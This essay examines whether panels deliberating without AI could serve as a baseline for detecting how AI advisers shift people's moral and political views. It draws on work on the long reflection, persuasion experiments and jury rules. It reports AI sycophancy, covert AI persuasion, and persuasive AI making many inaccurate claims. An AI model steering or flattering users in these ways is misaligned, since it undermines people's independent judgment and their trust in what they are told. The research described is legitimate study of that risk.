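# Unassisted human deliberation as a baseline for AI-assisted reflection

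## Why keep people deliberating without AI

Unassisted human deliberation is discussion and judgment by people without help from artificial intelligence (AI). It serves as a baseline when two similar groups think through the same moral or political question, one without AI and one with it, and someone compares their conclusions. The group without AI is the unassisted panel, which follows a stated rule excluding AI. The group with AI is the assisted panel, and the difference between the two panels' conclusions is the divergence.

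The idea draws on two fields that have had little contact. Philosophers who study humanity's long-term future have asked how a whole civilisation might decide what it values. Political scientists have spent decades bringing randomly chosen citizens together to deliberate, and have learned much about how to do it. Nobody appears to have published a plan for a civilisation-wide reflection that includes a citizens' body kept free of AI. The closest proposal is a sketch by Paul Christiano, who works on making AI systems do what people intend. Anything beyond his sketch has to come from related proposals and from experiments that people ran for other reasons.

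### The long reflection

The long reflection is a proposed period in which humanity works out what it values before making choices it cannot undo. The philosopher William MacAskill had described it in interviews by 2018, and his colleague Toby Ord discussed it at length in his book *The Precipice* (2020). Ord's strategy for humanity, which *What is existential security?* quotes, has three phases. Humanity first reaches existential security, a state in which the risk of extinction or permanent collapse is low and stays low. It then holds the long reflection, and finally achieves its potential.

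The motive for a long period of reflection is the risk of moral error. MacAskill's example is Aristotle, who was clever and morally serious but still defended slavery. People alive now probably hold views that will look as bad to their descendants, and a civilisation that spread to other stars on the basis of those views could fix them in place for a very long time. This is called lock-in, which means that a decision or a set of values becomes practically impossible to reverse. Delay seems a minor drawback compared with that risk. The EA Forum's *Long reflection* collects proposals for the length of the pause, which range from Ord's "centuries (or more)" to MacAskill's perhaps a million years. Ord compares the pause to the Renaissance, which lasted for centuries while ordinary life continued, and he does not expect everyone to spend all that time deliberating.

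Critics doubt that the reflection could start with all the major questions still open. Felix Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* (2020), points out that MacAskill's version allows for people who have already enhanced their own minds, although whether to do that must be one of the main questions for the reflection. Global government and space settlement are also main questions, but making humanity safe may require decisions about both before the reflection begins.

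AI advice is another case of Stocker's problem. Whether machines should help form people's moral views is a suitable question for a long reflection, but people are already settling it by habit. According to *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, hundreds of millions of people already consult AI about therapy, political opinions and how to treat others. So the question of whether to keep a baseline of unassisted deliberation matters even to someone who thinks the long reflection will never happen.

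### What an adviser does, and how it can steer

An AI adviser is an AI system that people consult while forming a view on what is right or what to do. An AI mediator, by contrast, runs or summarises a discussion among people without advising anyone in particular. In MacAskill's early picture of the long reflection, AI systems would do moral philosophy and present arguments to people, who would keep the final judgment and hand it over very gradually, if at all. Later proposals add more modest uses. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) lists fact-checking, forecasting, coaching on large personal decisions and strategic advice for politicians. In *AI strategy given the need for good reflection* (2024), Cotton-Barratt hopes for systems truthful enough to act as trusted witnesses between parties, and for assistants that help people digest complicated material.

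AI tools for reflection could do a lot of good. Forethought thinks a society is more likely to fail by relying on AI too little than too much, because of distrust, bureaucratic rules and lack of time to adapt. The case for an unassisted panel is compatible with that view. It rests on the narrower worry that AI could steer people, which means moving them toward a conclusion by means other than reasons they would accept on full inspection, whether or not anyone intends it.

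Developers train AI systems partly on people's ratings of their answers. Raters can tell immediately whether an explanation convinces them, but checking whether it is correct takes an expert, and in moral philosophy experts disagree about what would make an answer correct. This training therefore rewards convincing answers more reliably than correct ones, especially on the questions a long reflection is meant to address. One familiar result is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to praise whatever its user believes. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, MacAskill grants that companies may remove the worst forms of sycophancy, but he worries that systems could still subtly reinforce their users' existing political and ethical views.

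An AI adviser can also influence people through its choice of which facts to mention and when, a choice every adviser has to make. MacAskill expects that many people will have no strong view on a given matter and will be content to follow the adviser's lead, more so as years of good service build trust. A handful of companies currently decide how AI advisers make these choices, and within each company the decision may rest with a few people.

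Designers of any AI system have to choose where it falls on a spectrum that MacAskill describes. At one end is a wholly obedient system that, like a hammer, can be put to any use, and at the other is a system with goals entirely its own. Given an ethical dilemma, the obedient system works out what the user wants at that moment. MacAskill would prefer a system that helps the user reflect and reach a more considered view, though he wouldn't want it to go nearly as far as declaring that Kant was right. Many people would agree with him but still want to know how much such a system had changed their views.

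AI could still steer people's beliefs even if researchers solved alignment in the narrow sense, so that AI systems reliably did what their users asked. Some alignment researchers were making this argument by 2021. People generally want to keep their convictions and pass them on. An obedient and highly persuasive AI would help them do both, which would favour the doctrines whose followers try hardest to spread them. Groups that feared one another's AI systems would then have reason to shut themselves and their children off from outside argument. Society as a whole could lose its ability to reflect together, even if every AI did as it was told. The argument depends on AI being highly persuasive, and in 2021 there was little evidence on whether it would be.

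### How persuasive AI is now

There is much more evidence today. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, run between October 2025 and May 2026, in which 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations. In three of the four, each person rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions from 0 to 100. Software then paired them at random with an AI or a human persuader, without telling them which. They talked for a median of 14 minutes, then rated their agreement again.

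A third group served as the control arm, the condition in which people go through everything except the persuasion being tested. They chatted with an AI about a neutral, non-political topic. Their results show how much ratings would have changed anyway, since some people change an answer merely because a researcher asks twice. The persuasive effect is the average final rating among people who met a persuader minus the average in the control arm, adjusted for everyone's starting rating. By that measure, AI moved people about 13 points, and every group of humans moved them less.

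| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The researchers gave the debaters every advantage they could think of. The debaters, four of them world champions, picked the issues, prepared for about eight paid hours each and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Forty-three of them came back for another eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They still finished about four points behind the AI. The fourth experiment measured donations. People could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to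 a canvasser from a firm that used to raise funds for that charity. Compared with the control arm, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence.

The researchers told the AI to change minds, and an adviser would have no such instruction. But the AI's lead came from supplying a lot of information quickly, which people also want from an adviser. It wrote replies of nearly 300 words in under a second, while debaters took a minute and a half to write about 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, its checkable factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and its lead over the coached debaters vanished. Across the experimental arms, the number of claims a persuader made predicted the size of the effect very closely, and better than the number of accurate claims did. This suggests that an adviser that answers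 quickly and at length, and slightly favors one side in the facts it picks, might well move people in the same way without being asked to, though the experiments did not test this.

The people in the conversations were also poor judges of their partners' accuracy. The share of a partner's claims that were false was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether people felt the partner had lied or made things up. So a society could not find out whether its advisers were misleading it just by asking the users.

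When the researchers followed up with 2,782 of the participants in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. It is somewhat reassuring that the effect of one conversation with a stranger mostly wears off, at least among paid volunteers typing to each other online. The same can't be assumed of an adviser that someone consults every day for years, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effect.

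### The missing comparison

Hackenburg and colleagues could measure the AI's influence only because they had kept some people away from it. A society in which everyone reflects with the same few AI advisers has no such comparison group, so it could not tell how its views would otherwise have developed. It could not create one later either, because nobody would be left whose views had formed without the advisers.

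Relying on the same AI adviser would undermine the evidence the long reflection is supposed to produce. In a passage Stocker quotes, MacAskill hopes that if there is a correct moral view, well-informed people with a vast amount of time would converge on it. Convergence is good evidence when people reach the view independently, but people who share an adviser may agree because of the adviser's bias.

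Shared errors limit how much accuracy a crowd can gain from its size. Suppose a question has a numerical answer, such as how much weight to give to people born a thousand years from now, and each of *n* people estimates it with an error of variance σ². If the errors are independent, the average of the estimates has variance σ²/*n*, and a large enough crowd can get as close to the answer as anyone likes. If each pair of errors has a correlation ρ, the variance of the average is σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*], which never falls below ρσ² however many people join in. With a correlation of only 0.1, the average of ten billion estimates is about as accurate as the average of ten independent ones. People of the same century share many errors even without AI, and an unassisted panel would share them too. It would lack only the errors that came from the AI adviser, which the comparison is meant to expose.

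Existing institutions called mini-publics could supply such a panel. A mini-public is a group of citizens chosen by lot to learn about a public question and discuss it. The best-known kind, the citizens' assembly, usually has 100 to 150 members and meets over several weekends. Organisers adjust the draw so that the group resembles the population, provide balanced material and speakers from different sides, and put facilitators at the tables. At the end, the members agree on recommendations or vote on them.

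A deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin devised in the late 1980s, is a mini-public built around a survey. Participants answer a set of questions, read a balanced briefing, talk in small moderated groups, question experts who disagree with one another, and then answer the same questions again. The change in their answers is an estimate of how public opinion would move if everyone had the chance to think the matter through. Researchers could run a deliberative poll or another kind of mini-public twice on the same question, once with AI and once without.

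Even the case for handing decisions over to AI seems to need some people, at some point, whose judgment the candidate AIs did not help to form. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that most high-stakes decisions should eventually go to AI systems that revise their values in response to moral argument, because such systems could be wiser than people as well as faster. He would first want proof that they are good at philosophy, and he suggests surveying professional philosophers on whether the AIs surpass the best humans as one test. Philosophers who had spent ten years using the same AIs to sharpen their sense of a good argument would be questionable judges of that.

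A panel deliberating without AI might serve any of three purposes. It might set a standard of correctness, so that its conclusion counts as the right answer, or the best available guess, and an AI-assisted panel that concludes otherwise has made a mistake. It might help detect drift, so that a difference between the panels is a sign that AI has changed people's views and a reason to find out how, without presuming which panel is right. Or it might provide consent, giving a decision authority because the people bound by it, or a fair sample of them, accepted it for reasons they could follow for themselves. A panel might be entitled to refuse consent even if it knew too little to set a standard of correctness.

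## Parallel panels, staged assistance and cooling-off periods

Organisers who want to compare deliberation with and without AI could run two panels at the same time, only one of them with AI, or have a single panel vote before and after it gets AI help. A community could also keep AI out of its deliberations for decades while everyone else uses it. These arrangements differ enormously in cost, and each confounds the influence of AI with some other factor.

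### Two panels from one pool

The simplest design is a randomised trial. Organisers draw, say, 240 people by lot and survey them privately before anyone knows who will get AI. A second random draw splits the pool in half. Both halves read the same briefing, hear the same speakers and talk for the same number of hours, but only one half can consult an AI adviser. At the end everyone answers the survey again, and the divergence is the difference between the two panels' average final answers. Because the split is random, keener or better-educated people cannot skew the result by choosing the AI.

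Two panels can also diverge by chance. If final answers on a 0–100 scale have a standard deviation of 25 and each panel has 120 people, the difference between the averages has a standard error of 25 × √(2/120), or about 3.2 points. Two panels that both avoided AI would therefore still differ by more than 6 points about one time in twenty. The real margin is wider because the answers of people who talk to one another are not independent. If members sit at tables of ten, and answers from the same table have a correlation of 0.1, the variance rises by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 and the margin grows to almost 9 points. AI systems told to change people's minds now shift answers by about 13 points, and an ordinary adviser may well shift them less. Adjusting for people's starting answers narrows the margin, but it doesn't help if a brilliant speaker or domineering chair sways a whole panel. Several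 pairs of small panels would therefore be safer than one pair of large panels.

Even a large and reliable divergence has many possible causes. The assisted panel gets more facts, faster answers and any slant the adviser has, and the divergence reflects their combined effect. Extra arms with weaker models could help separate these effects.

The result also holds only for the adviser that the panel used. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) shows how much AI models can differ in persuasiveness. It reports three experiments with 76,977 participants, counting people again each time they took part. The method was much the same as in the team's 2026 experiments, but without human persuaders. British adults talked for about nine minutes with one of 19 AI models instructed to persuade them. Across the models, ten times more computing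 power in training was associated with only 1.6 points more persuasion. Yet two releases of GPT-4o moved people by 8.6 points (August 2024) and 11.8 points (March 2025). The researchers attribute this gap to post-training, the further training that a developer gives a model after it has learned to predict text.

They also did their own post-training, training a second model to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion and using it to pick the best of at least 12 candidate replies at every turn. For a small, freely available model, this raised the opinion shift it produced from about 6 points to about 9, level with the older GPT-4o. Giving the AI personal information about the participant added less than half a point on average.

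A routine update could make a company's AI adviser noticeably more persuasive, perhaps without the company intending it. If that happened between a panel's meetings, the organisers might never find out. They would have to choose one version in advance, use it throughout, and repeat the comparison whenever the public moved to a different one.

### One panel that votes three times

A staged design needs only one panel. Members deliberate without AI and vote. They then get the AI adviser, discuss the question again and vote a second time. After a set period at home without AI, they return and vote a third time. The shift between the first two votes is an estimate of what the AI changed, and the third vote suggests how much of that change lasted.

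The design needs fewer people because it compares each member's second answer with their first. If the two answers have a correlation of 0.8, the change between them has a standard deviation of 25 × √(2 × 0.2), or about 16 points. A single panel of 120 is then enough to measure the average change to within about 3 points, ignoring the effect of shared tables. With two panels of 120 and no adjustment for starting answers, the margin is about 6 points.

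Psychologists already use the first two stages to study advice, in what they call a judge-advisor system. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), for example, participants made a prediction and rated their confidence, saw an AI's prediction with an explanation, and then made a final prediction. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) gives the main reason for collecting an unassisted answer first. When someone agrees with a recommendation they saw before answering, researchers can't tell whether the AI influenced them or they would have made the same choice anyway.

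If the advice is a number, researchers can calculate how much weight a person gave it:

weight on advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it completely. Someone who starts at 40, hears 60 from the AI and ends at 50 has a weight of 0.5. The average weight in a pathology task in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) was 0.51, so participants moved about halfway towards the AI's answer on average. The formula doesn't work for an adviser that lays out considerations without recommending anything, which is how many people would want a moral adviser to behave. The organisers can then see how far members moved, but not whether they moved towards the AI.

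The bigger difficulty is that the second vote follows more discussion as well as AI help. Deliberative polls exist because people change their minds when they have more time to talk, so some of the shift would have happened anyway. Members may also stick to their first vote to look consistent, or to avoid looking as if a machine led them. The design of *Barriers to AI Adoption* deliberately let workers know that someone was tracking how often they took the AI's recommendation. That suited a study of people's concern for their image, but in a panel the same knowledge could hide some of the AI's influence.

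Organisers can control for the extra discussion by combining parallel panels with staged assistance. After the first vote, a random half of the tables gets another round of discussion with the AI, and the other half gets a round of the same length without it. Subtracting the second group's average change from the first group's leaves the part that the AI added.

### Does judging first make people rely less on AI?

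It seems plausible that people who have already committed to a view are harder to sway. If so, an early vote would protect the panel's judgment as well as record it. Introzzi tested this in *Enhancing Human-AI Collaboration*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Milano-Bicocca. About 40 people estimated the asking prices of London houses under three conditions: alone, with an AI's estimate visible from the start, and with the AI's estimate shown only after they had given their own.

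| Condition | Average error | Average distance from the AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | £125,411 | £128,771 |
| AI's estimate in view from the start | £84,802 | £39,241 |
| Own estimate first, then the AI's | £79,004 | £44,342 |

Judging first made no significant difference to accuracy or to how close people ended up to the AI. Either way, they closed roughly two thirds of the gap. Participants varied far more than the two orders did. In both orders, some finished about £30,000 from the AI's estimate and others about £80,000. This is a single small experiment, so it can't rule out a modest effect. The AI was better at the task than the participants, with an average error of £66,250, so it made sense for them to follow it, but a panel deciding a moral question has no equivalent of asking prices to check its answers against.

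There is some weak evidence on the other side. In *Bias by Necessity* (2026), a number shifted people's estimates toward it more when they saw it before the relevant information than when they saw it afterwards. But the numbers were arbitrary anchors, not advice, and the paper's reported effect size doesn't match its test statistic. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes that accountants record their own estimate, evidence and confidence before they see any AI output. It leaves open whether this would reduce harmful reliance or just make people hold on to a wrong first answer.

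An early vote is still worth recording. In Introzzi's experiment, expecting AI help did not make people's first estimates less accurate. Those estimates were off by £125,117 on average, almost exactly the same error as in estimates made with no AI. If panels behave similarly, a staged panel's first vote can stand in for the vote of an unassisted panel.

### What a cooling-off period would catch

A cooling-off period is a set time without AI between forming a view and making it binding. In the staged design it falls between the second vote and the third, and only the third counts. The delay is meant to let changes of mind that depended on the AI's fluency or a passing mood wear off before they affect the result.

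Several experiments suggest how long that takes. In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with people a month after they had talked with GPT-4o and found that 36 to 42 percent of the effect remained. Their accepted manuscript adds figures for people who had only read a 200-word persuasive message written by GPT-4o. The team's 2026 experiments had a follow-up after a longer wait.

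| What people encountered | Effect at first (points) | Wait | Effect left (points) | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message written by GPT-4o | 6.1 | 1 month | 3.0 | 50% |
| Conversation with GPT-4o, first set | 8.8 | 1 month | 3.2 | 36% |
| Conversation with GPT-4o, second set | 9.0 | 1 month | 3.8 | 42% |
| Conversation with a 2025–26 AI | 12.9 | 5–10 months | 1.9 | 14% |
| Conversation with a human persuader | 7.3 | 5–10 months | 0.4 | 5% |

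In the one-month figures, about 4 points of a 10-point shift remain after a month. Suppose an assembly adopts a proposal only if average support reaches 55 out of 100, and AI help raises support by 10 points. A proposal that starts at 48 rises to 58, falls back to 52 during the month and fails. One that starts at 52 rises to 62, falls back to 56 and passes, although it would have failed without the AI. Waiting a month therefore changes the result only for proposals that start between 45 and 51, while those that start between 51 and 55 still pass because of the AI.

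A longer wait would catch more of these, but with diminishing returns. If people kept 40 percent of the remaining effect every month, a 10-point shift would shrink to a tenth of a point after five months, but the later follow-up suggests that about 1.5 points would remain after most of a year. The comparison is rough because the two sets of experiments used different AI systems and issues, and the researchers did not preregister the later follow-up. Still, most of the fading seems to happen early, and a small remainder seems to last. A month might therefore be a reasonable default, with longer waits for decisions that are hard to reverse.

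The GPT-4o message kept half its effect. People who had talked with the AI had at first moved almost 3 points further than people who had read a single page, but a month later the difference had almost disappeared. A cooling-off period may therefore be a good way to remove whatever live conversation adds to the written argument.

Other studies found no fading, but they followed up after only two weeks. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), a chatbot shifted the moral judgments of about 50 people. The shift was slightly larger at the follow-up than on the day of the chat, though the later result was only just statistically significant. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) followed 400 people and found that a gain in intellectual humility, roughly the readiness to admit one may be wrong, was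 the same size after 14 days as at the start. How much an effect fades may depend on what the AI changed.

If people consult an adviser every day, its influence might never have time to fade. There is a little evidence on repeated exposure. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) describes a field experiment in which a chatbot covertly argued about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. After eight weeks it had moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the effect of one openly persuasive conversation, and the weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the effect was growing. This is reassuring about gradual, hidden persuasion on a single issue, but it doesn't settle what happens when people trust an adviser and go to it for its opinion.

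### Why fading does not prove steering

The third vote can't reliably separate steering from learning, because people forget sound arguments too. A member who came to support a policy because of solid evidence on its costs may remember little of that evidence a month later and drift back to the view their friends hold. In the 2026 experiments, the human persuaders' effect faded at least as much as the AI's. If fading were a sign of steering, this would suggest that the human debaters and canvassers steered people at least as much as the AI did.

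A lasting change isn't proof of learning either, since false information can stick. Accurate claims had no clear advantage over inaccurate ones in the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. In their 2025 experiments, telling the newer GPT-4o to argue from facts and evidence made it more persuasive but less accurate. Fact-checking rated 62 percent of its claims accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. Someone can remember a conclusion for years after forgetting the false statistic behind it. The study of moral judgments counted a change as persuasion whichever way the chatbot argued, so the persistence it found doesn't show whether people had moved towards better views.

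Whether people were steered depends on whether they would accept the reasons after inspecting them fully, and a cooling-off period alone does not have them do that. Before the third vote, organisers could give members a record of what the AI told them, with errors corrected and omitted counterarguments added, and ask whether they still held the view. If support fell much further than it did in a group that only waited, that would be much better evidence of steering than a drop in support after waiting alone.

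### A community that goes on slowly

Panels that meet for a few weekends cannot show what decades of relying on AI advice do to a society. Finding out would require some people to keep deliberating without it for just as long. Christiano sketched a similar arrangement in 2021.

Christiano saw a tension between deliberation, in which people work out what they want and learn from one another, and competition, in which they make money, run campaigns and fight wars. Competition rewards whichever beliefs help a group to win, and he expected AI to speed it up. Pausing competition until people had finished thinking would require rivals to give up economic growth as well as fighting, because growth could give one of them an advantage later. He preferred to separate deliberation from competition. People would let AI systems that reliably acted on their behalf compete for them while they deliberated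 at their own pace. Once they knew what they wanted, they would tell the AIs how to use the wealth and influence they had built up.

The people in this picture lead recognisable lives, "isolated from the incomprehensible". They change their norms and nature slowly, over generations, even if technology could make them far cleverer overnight. Christiano thinks of their lives, rather than the activities of the AI systems, as the main human story.

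He did not suggest banning AI advice among them or comparing their conclusions with anyone else's, and he expected people to delegate more as they came to trust AI judgment. Adding the ban and the comparison would turn his sketch into a long-term version of the unassisted panel, in which a community deliberates without AI and answers the same questions as the rest of society every few years.

Such a comparison would capture slow effects that no panel could, but it would mix them with the other effects of living apart. People who volunteer for a life without AI advice already differ from their neighbours at the start. Over the years they would also read different things and raise their children differently, and all of these differences would contribute to the gap between them and everyone else.

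Christiano also had doubts, mainly about persuasion. People need to talk to each other to deliberate well, but talking also lets them mislead and manipulate each other, and he saw no clean way to allow one without the other. Groups could split up and think separately, perhaps for a very long time, before they reconvened, but one might turn hostile while they were apart, and the others would have trouble telling. They might have to share detailed records of their history before anyone could negotiate in good faith. The balance of power could also shift while they talked. Two groups might be willing to agree to treat each other fairly while neither knew which would come out ahead, but they might lose the chance if they waited until one had clearly won.

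Wei Dai, whose earlier writing inspired much of Christiano's discussion of persuasion, objected that deliberation may depend on competition. Today's standards of reasoning came largely from the European Enlightenment, and on Dai's account they spread because Europeans conquered other societies, or because those societies wanted to avoid conquest or match European living standards. Without that pressure, standards of argument might drift at random, as clothing fashions do, and nobody knows how to prevent it. Christiano partly agreed. He had already noted that a community with badly broken ways of thinking normally loses out to people with more accurate views, and that decoupling would remove this check. But he saw little evidence that societies backslide permanently. Dai replied that direct evidence about the far future is hard to get, and pointed to what he considered severe backsliding already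 under way.

Dai also guessed that bad deliberation would waste more than half of the future's potential value, while Christiano guessed about 20 percent, with perhaps half of that coming from mistakes that the wisest people alive could avoid. These were rough guesses in an online discussion, but even 20 percent would be a large loss.

Dai's worry is serious for anyone who wants to use such a community as a baseline, because if its standards of argument decayed, a growing gap between it and the rest of society might have little to do with AI. Founding several communities isolated from one another would help. If they drifted as far from each other as from the outside world, AI would be a poor explanation for the gap. But the project would need a lot of time. Christiano had imagined ten years or more of human deliberation, perhaps as much as a generation, and conceded in the same discussion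 that even this might not be realistic.

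## What counts as unassisted judgment

Comparing panels with and without AI only makes sense if organisers can define unassisted deliberation. A sceptic might object that nobody deliberates without help, since people have always thought with the aid of writing, books, experts and one another. Members of a mini-public get more of this aid than most people do in ordinary life, because they have briefings, speakers and facilitators. *Why Proposers and Disposers need to be kept distinct* (2021), a post on a blog about choosing citizens by lot, notes how heavily such bodies rely on procedural rules and trained moderators. The sceptic concludes that if a panel can have all this help and still count as unassisted, "unassisted" just means without a technology that the organisers distrust.

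### Tools as parts of the mind

A more radical version of the objection comes from the philosophy of mind. In *The Extended Mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) argued that tools can be parts of a person's mind. One of their examples is the video game Tetris, in which players must judge whether a falling shape will fit a gap. Rotating the shape mentally takes about a second, while rotating it on the screen takes about 0.3 seconds, including the time to choose the button. Players often press the button just to find out whether the shape fits. If a brain implant rotated the shape, it would seem natural to call that thinking. Clark and Chalmers see no good reason to describe the on-screen rotation differently just because it happens outside the skull.

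Clark and Chalmers extend the argument to beliefs. Inga hears about an exhibition, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, finds the same address in the notebook he always carries. The notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so Clark and Chalmers conclude that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked it up. On this view, the resource must generally be there when the person needs it. Otto's notebook can meet this condition even though someone could take it away, just as memory can even though people lose access to it when they are asleep or drunk.

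Otto's notebook is such a clear case because it meets four conditions: he consults it whenever it is relevant, he can easily get at the information, he accepts that information automatically, and he wrote it down because he had already accepted it. In 1998 Clark and Chalmers thought the internet would probably fail several of these conditions for most people. An AI adviser on a phone could meet the first three for anyone who consults it about everything and trusts the answers. It would normally fail the fourth, since its answers are new to the user, but Clark and Chalmers weren't sure that the fourth was necessary. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, place thinking with generative AI somewhere between creating something oneself and extending one's mind with an outside tool.

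If an adviser can be part of someone's mind, an unassisted panel might only show how people think with part of their mind missing. Clark and Chalmers hold that removing an external component lowers a person's competence just as removing part of the brain would. They add that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), Clark calls it our "basic nature" to build hybrid thinking systems.

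But this argument only addresses where a mind ends. The case for an unassisted panel depends on who can change what is in it. Otto wrote his own notebook, whereas a company trains the adviser and can alter it overnight. Clark and Chalmers ask whether Otto would believe an entry somebody had tampered with, and leave the question open. Either way, Otto would want to know about the tampering. Accepting the adviser's answers automatically helps qualify it as part of the user's mind, but also makes the user easier to steer through it. Comparing people with and without the adviser can show how it affects them, which is worth knowing whether it is a tool or part of their minds.

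### A juror with a notebook, a search engine and a chatbot

Courts have long had to decide which aids to thinking to allow. A juror in a negligence trial, for example, might have access to a notebook, a search engine and a chatbot.

The juror can probably use the notebook. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, publishes model instructions for trial judges to read to jurors. Under *1.18 Taking Notes*, she may take notes but should rely on her own memory and not let her notes or another juror's influence her too much. The court treats the notebook as an aid to her mind, though Clark and Chalmers might call it part of it.

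The Ninth Circuit's *1.15 Conduct of the Jury* bars jurors from searching the internet or consulting dictionaries and other reference works. Witnesses testify under oath and the trial tests their accuracy, but nobody has tested what a juror finds for herself. In England and Wales, the *Juries Act 1974* makes it a crime for jurors to research their case, which can include asking someone a question. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 5021. Electronic Evidence* (2025) says jurors may use a court computer to look at exhibits but not to go online. These rules therefore focus more on what a juror does with a device than on the device itself.

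A juror who asks a chatbot for the legal definition of negligence is doing research, which existing rules forbid. The National Law Review's *A New Threat to a Fair Trial* (2026) argues that this is more dangerous than a web search because readers know that a Wikipedia article is informal, while a chatbot gives a confident, legal-sounding answer with citations. That answer may apply the wrong state's law or cite invented cases. The article urges lawyers to request jury instructions that ban generative AI by name.

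Suppose instead that she types in only her own notes on the evidence and asks which side has the stronger case. She is asking for a judgment, which is the jury's job, rather than for new facts. An instruction from the U.S. District Court for the District of New Mexico seems to cover this, because it bars electronic tools that would help jurors decide as well as those that would supply information. Yet the same instruction allows jurors to draw on their professional and educational backgrounds. An engineer on the jury can use what she already knows about metal fatigue, but no juror may look it up. Jurors can also help one another, though under the Ninth Circuit's *3.2 Consideration of Evidence* they may discuss the case only with their fellow jurors.

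These rules make sense as a way to base the verdict on evidence that both sides could challenge, but would make little sense as a limit on how much help a juror gets, since an engineer may help far more than a dictionary. The organisers of an unassisted panel have a different purpose, so they should draw the line elsewhere. They could hand out dictionaries but might forbid an AI tool that only tidied members' notes, because it could influence members by what it left out.

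### Free of one kind of influence

A baseline for measuring AI's influence only has to be free of AI, even though the sceptic is right that no panel is free of all help. People in the control arm of a drug trial still eat, sleep and take their other medicines, and this doesn't make the trial incoherent. Likewise, if the panels with and without AI have the same briefing, speakers and facilitators, those aids can't by themselves explain why the panels diverge.

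Aids such as briefings can still affect the size of the divergence. AI might add a lot to a thin briefing and very little to an excellent one, so the divergence measures what AI adds for people who already have a particular set of aids. Organisers also need a reason to single out AI, since by the same logic they could hold a panel without newspapers. The main reason is that almost everyone could come to rely on the same few AI advisers, whereas there are more newspapers and many people ignore them.

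A relative baseline is enough to detect drift, but using it as a standard of correctness would require a further argument that judgment formed with books and facilitators is more reliable than judgment formed with AI.

### Why other people belong in the baseline

Research on reasoning suggests that the unassisted baseline should let people deliberate together rather than alone. Mercier and Sperber, in *Why do humans reason?* (2011), argue that reasoning evolved mainly so that people could produce and evaluate arguments in conversation. Someone who wants to persuade others does well to collect points for their own side and let the listeners find the objections. This would explain confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and interpret evidence in ways that favour what one already believes. People who reason alone have the same bias but no one to raise the objections they miss.

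In the Wason selection task, participants see four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, and choose which to turn over to test a rule such as "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other". The right answer is the vowel and the odd number. About 10 percent of people get it right alone, but about 80 percent do in groups. The transcripts show that most members changed their answers once someone had convinced them they were wrong, rather than simply deferring to whoever seemed cleverest. Groups do worse when everyone agrees from the start, because members then give each other more reasons for the view they share and come to hold it more strongly.

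The evolutionary explanation is harder to establish than these findings, but the choice of baseline depends only on the findings. A bigger worry is that the card problem, unlike most moral questions, has a provable answer. Mercier and Landemore (2012), in *Reasoning Is for Arguing*, think the results carry over at least partly to politics, as long as some answers to political questions are better than others.

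One definition of public deliberation helps separate it from other kinds of talk by requiring a feedback loop between at least two opinions. One person makes an argument, another weighs it from a different point of view and replies, and the first weighs the reply. Under this definition, two actors reciting a transcript of that exchange are not deliberating. Someone reading an article deliberates only if they look for arguments on both sides and give each a real chance to change their mind.

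By this standard, talking to an AI instructed to persuade is more like reading an interactive article, because the AI will defend the same position whatever the person says. A sycophantic adviser resembles a like-minded friend, and the theory predicts that it would strengthen the user's initial view. An adviser that argued against its users might well improve their reasoning, so an assisted panel could reason better than an unassisted one on some questions. The fair comparison for any of these advisers is a group of people who disagree with one another, and choosing members by lot helps provide that disagreement.

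### Three rules for keeping AI out

Organisers still need a rule that a facilitator can apply. They could exclude helpers by source, by capability or by provenance.

A source rule bans AI output. It suits a comparison well because it removes exactly what the other panel has, but it is hard to decide what counts as AI output. Automatic captions, machine translation, the summary above a list of search results and slides that a speaker drafted with a chatbot would all count. A very strict version would exclude a doctor's testimony about a drug that researchers discovered with AI, and over time it would exclude more and more of what people know. A workable version could keep AI from writing or selecting what members see and hear, but allow findings made with AI if a human expert has checked them and can defend them under questioning. If a deaf member needs automatic captions, both panels should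 have them.

A capability rule bans any helper, human or machine, that is far better than the members at the relevant task. It addresses the worry that people can't check an adviser who greatly outperforms them. The task has to be something like constructing persuasive arguments, since a calculator is far better than people at arithmetic but doesn't influence their views on justice. The rule also needs a threshold for "far better". Elite debaters are much more persuasive than laypeople, so a strict threshold would exclude them along with the AI. A model's size isn't a reliable guide to its persuasiveness, since post-training can make a small model considerably more persuasive.

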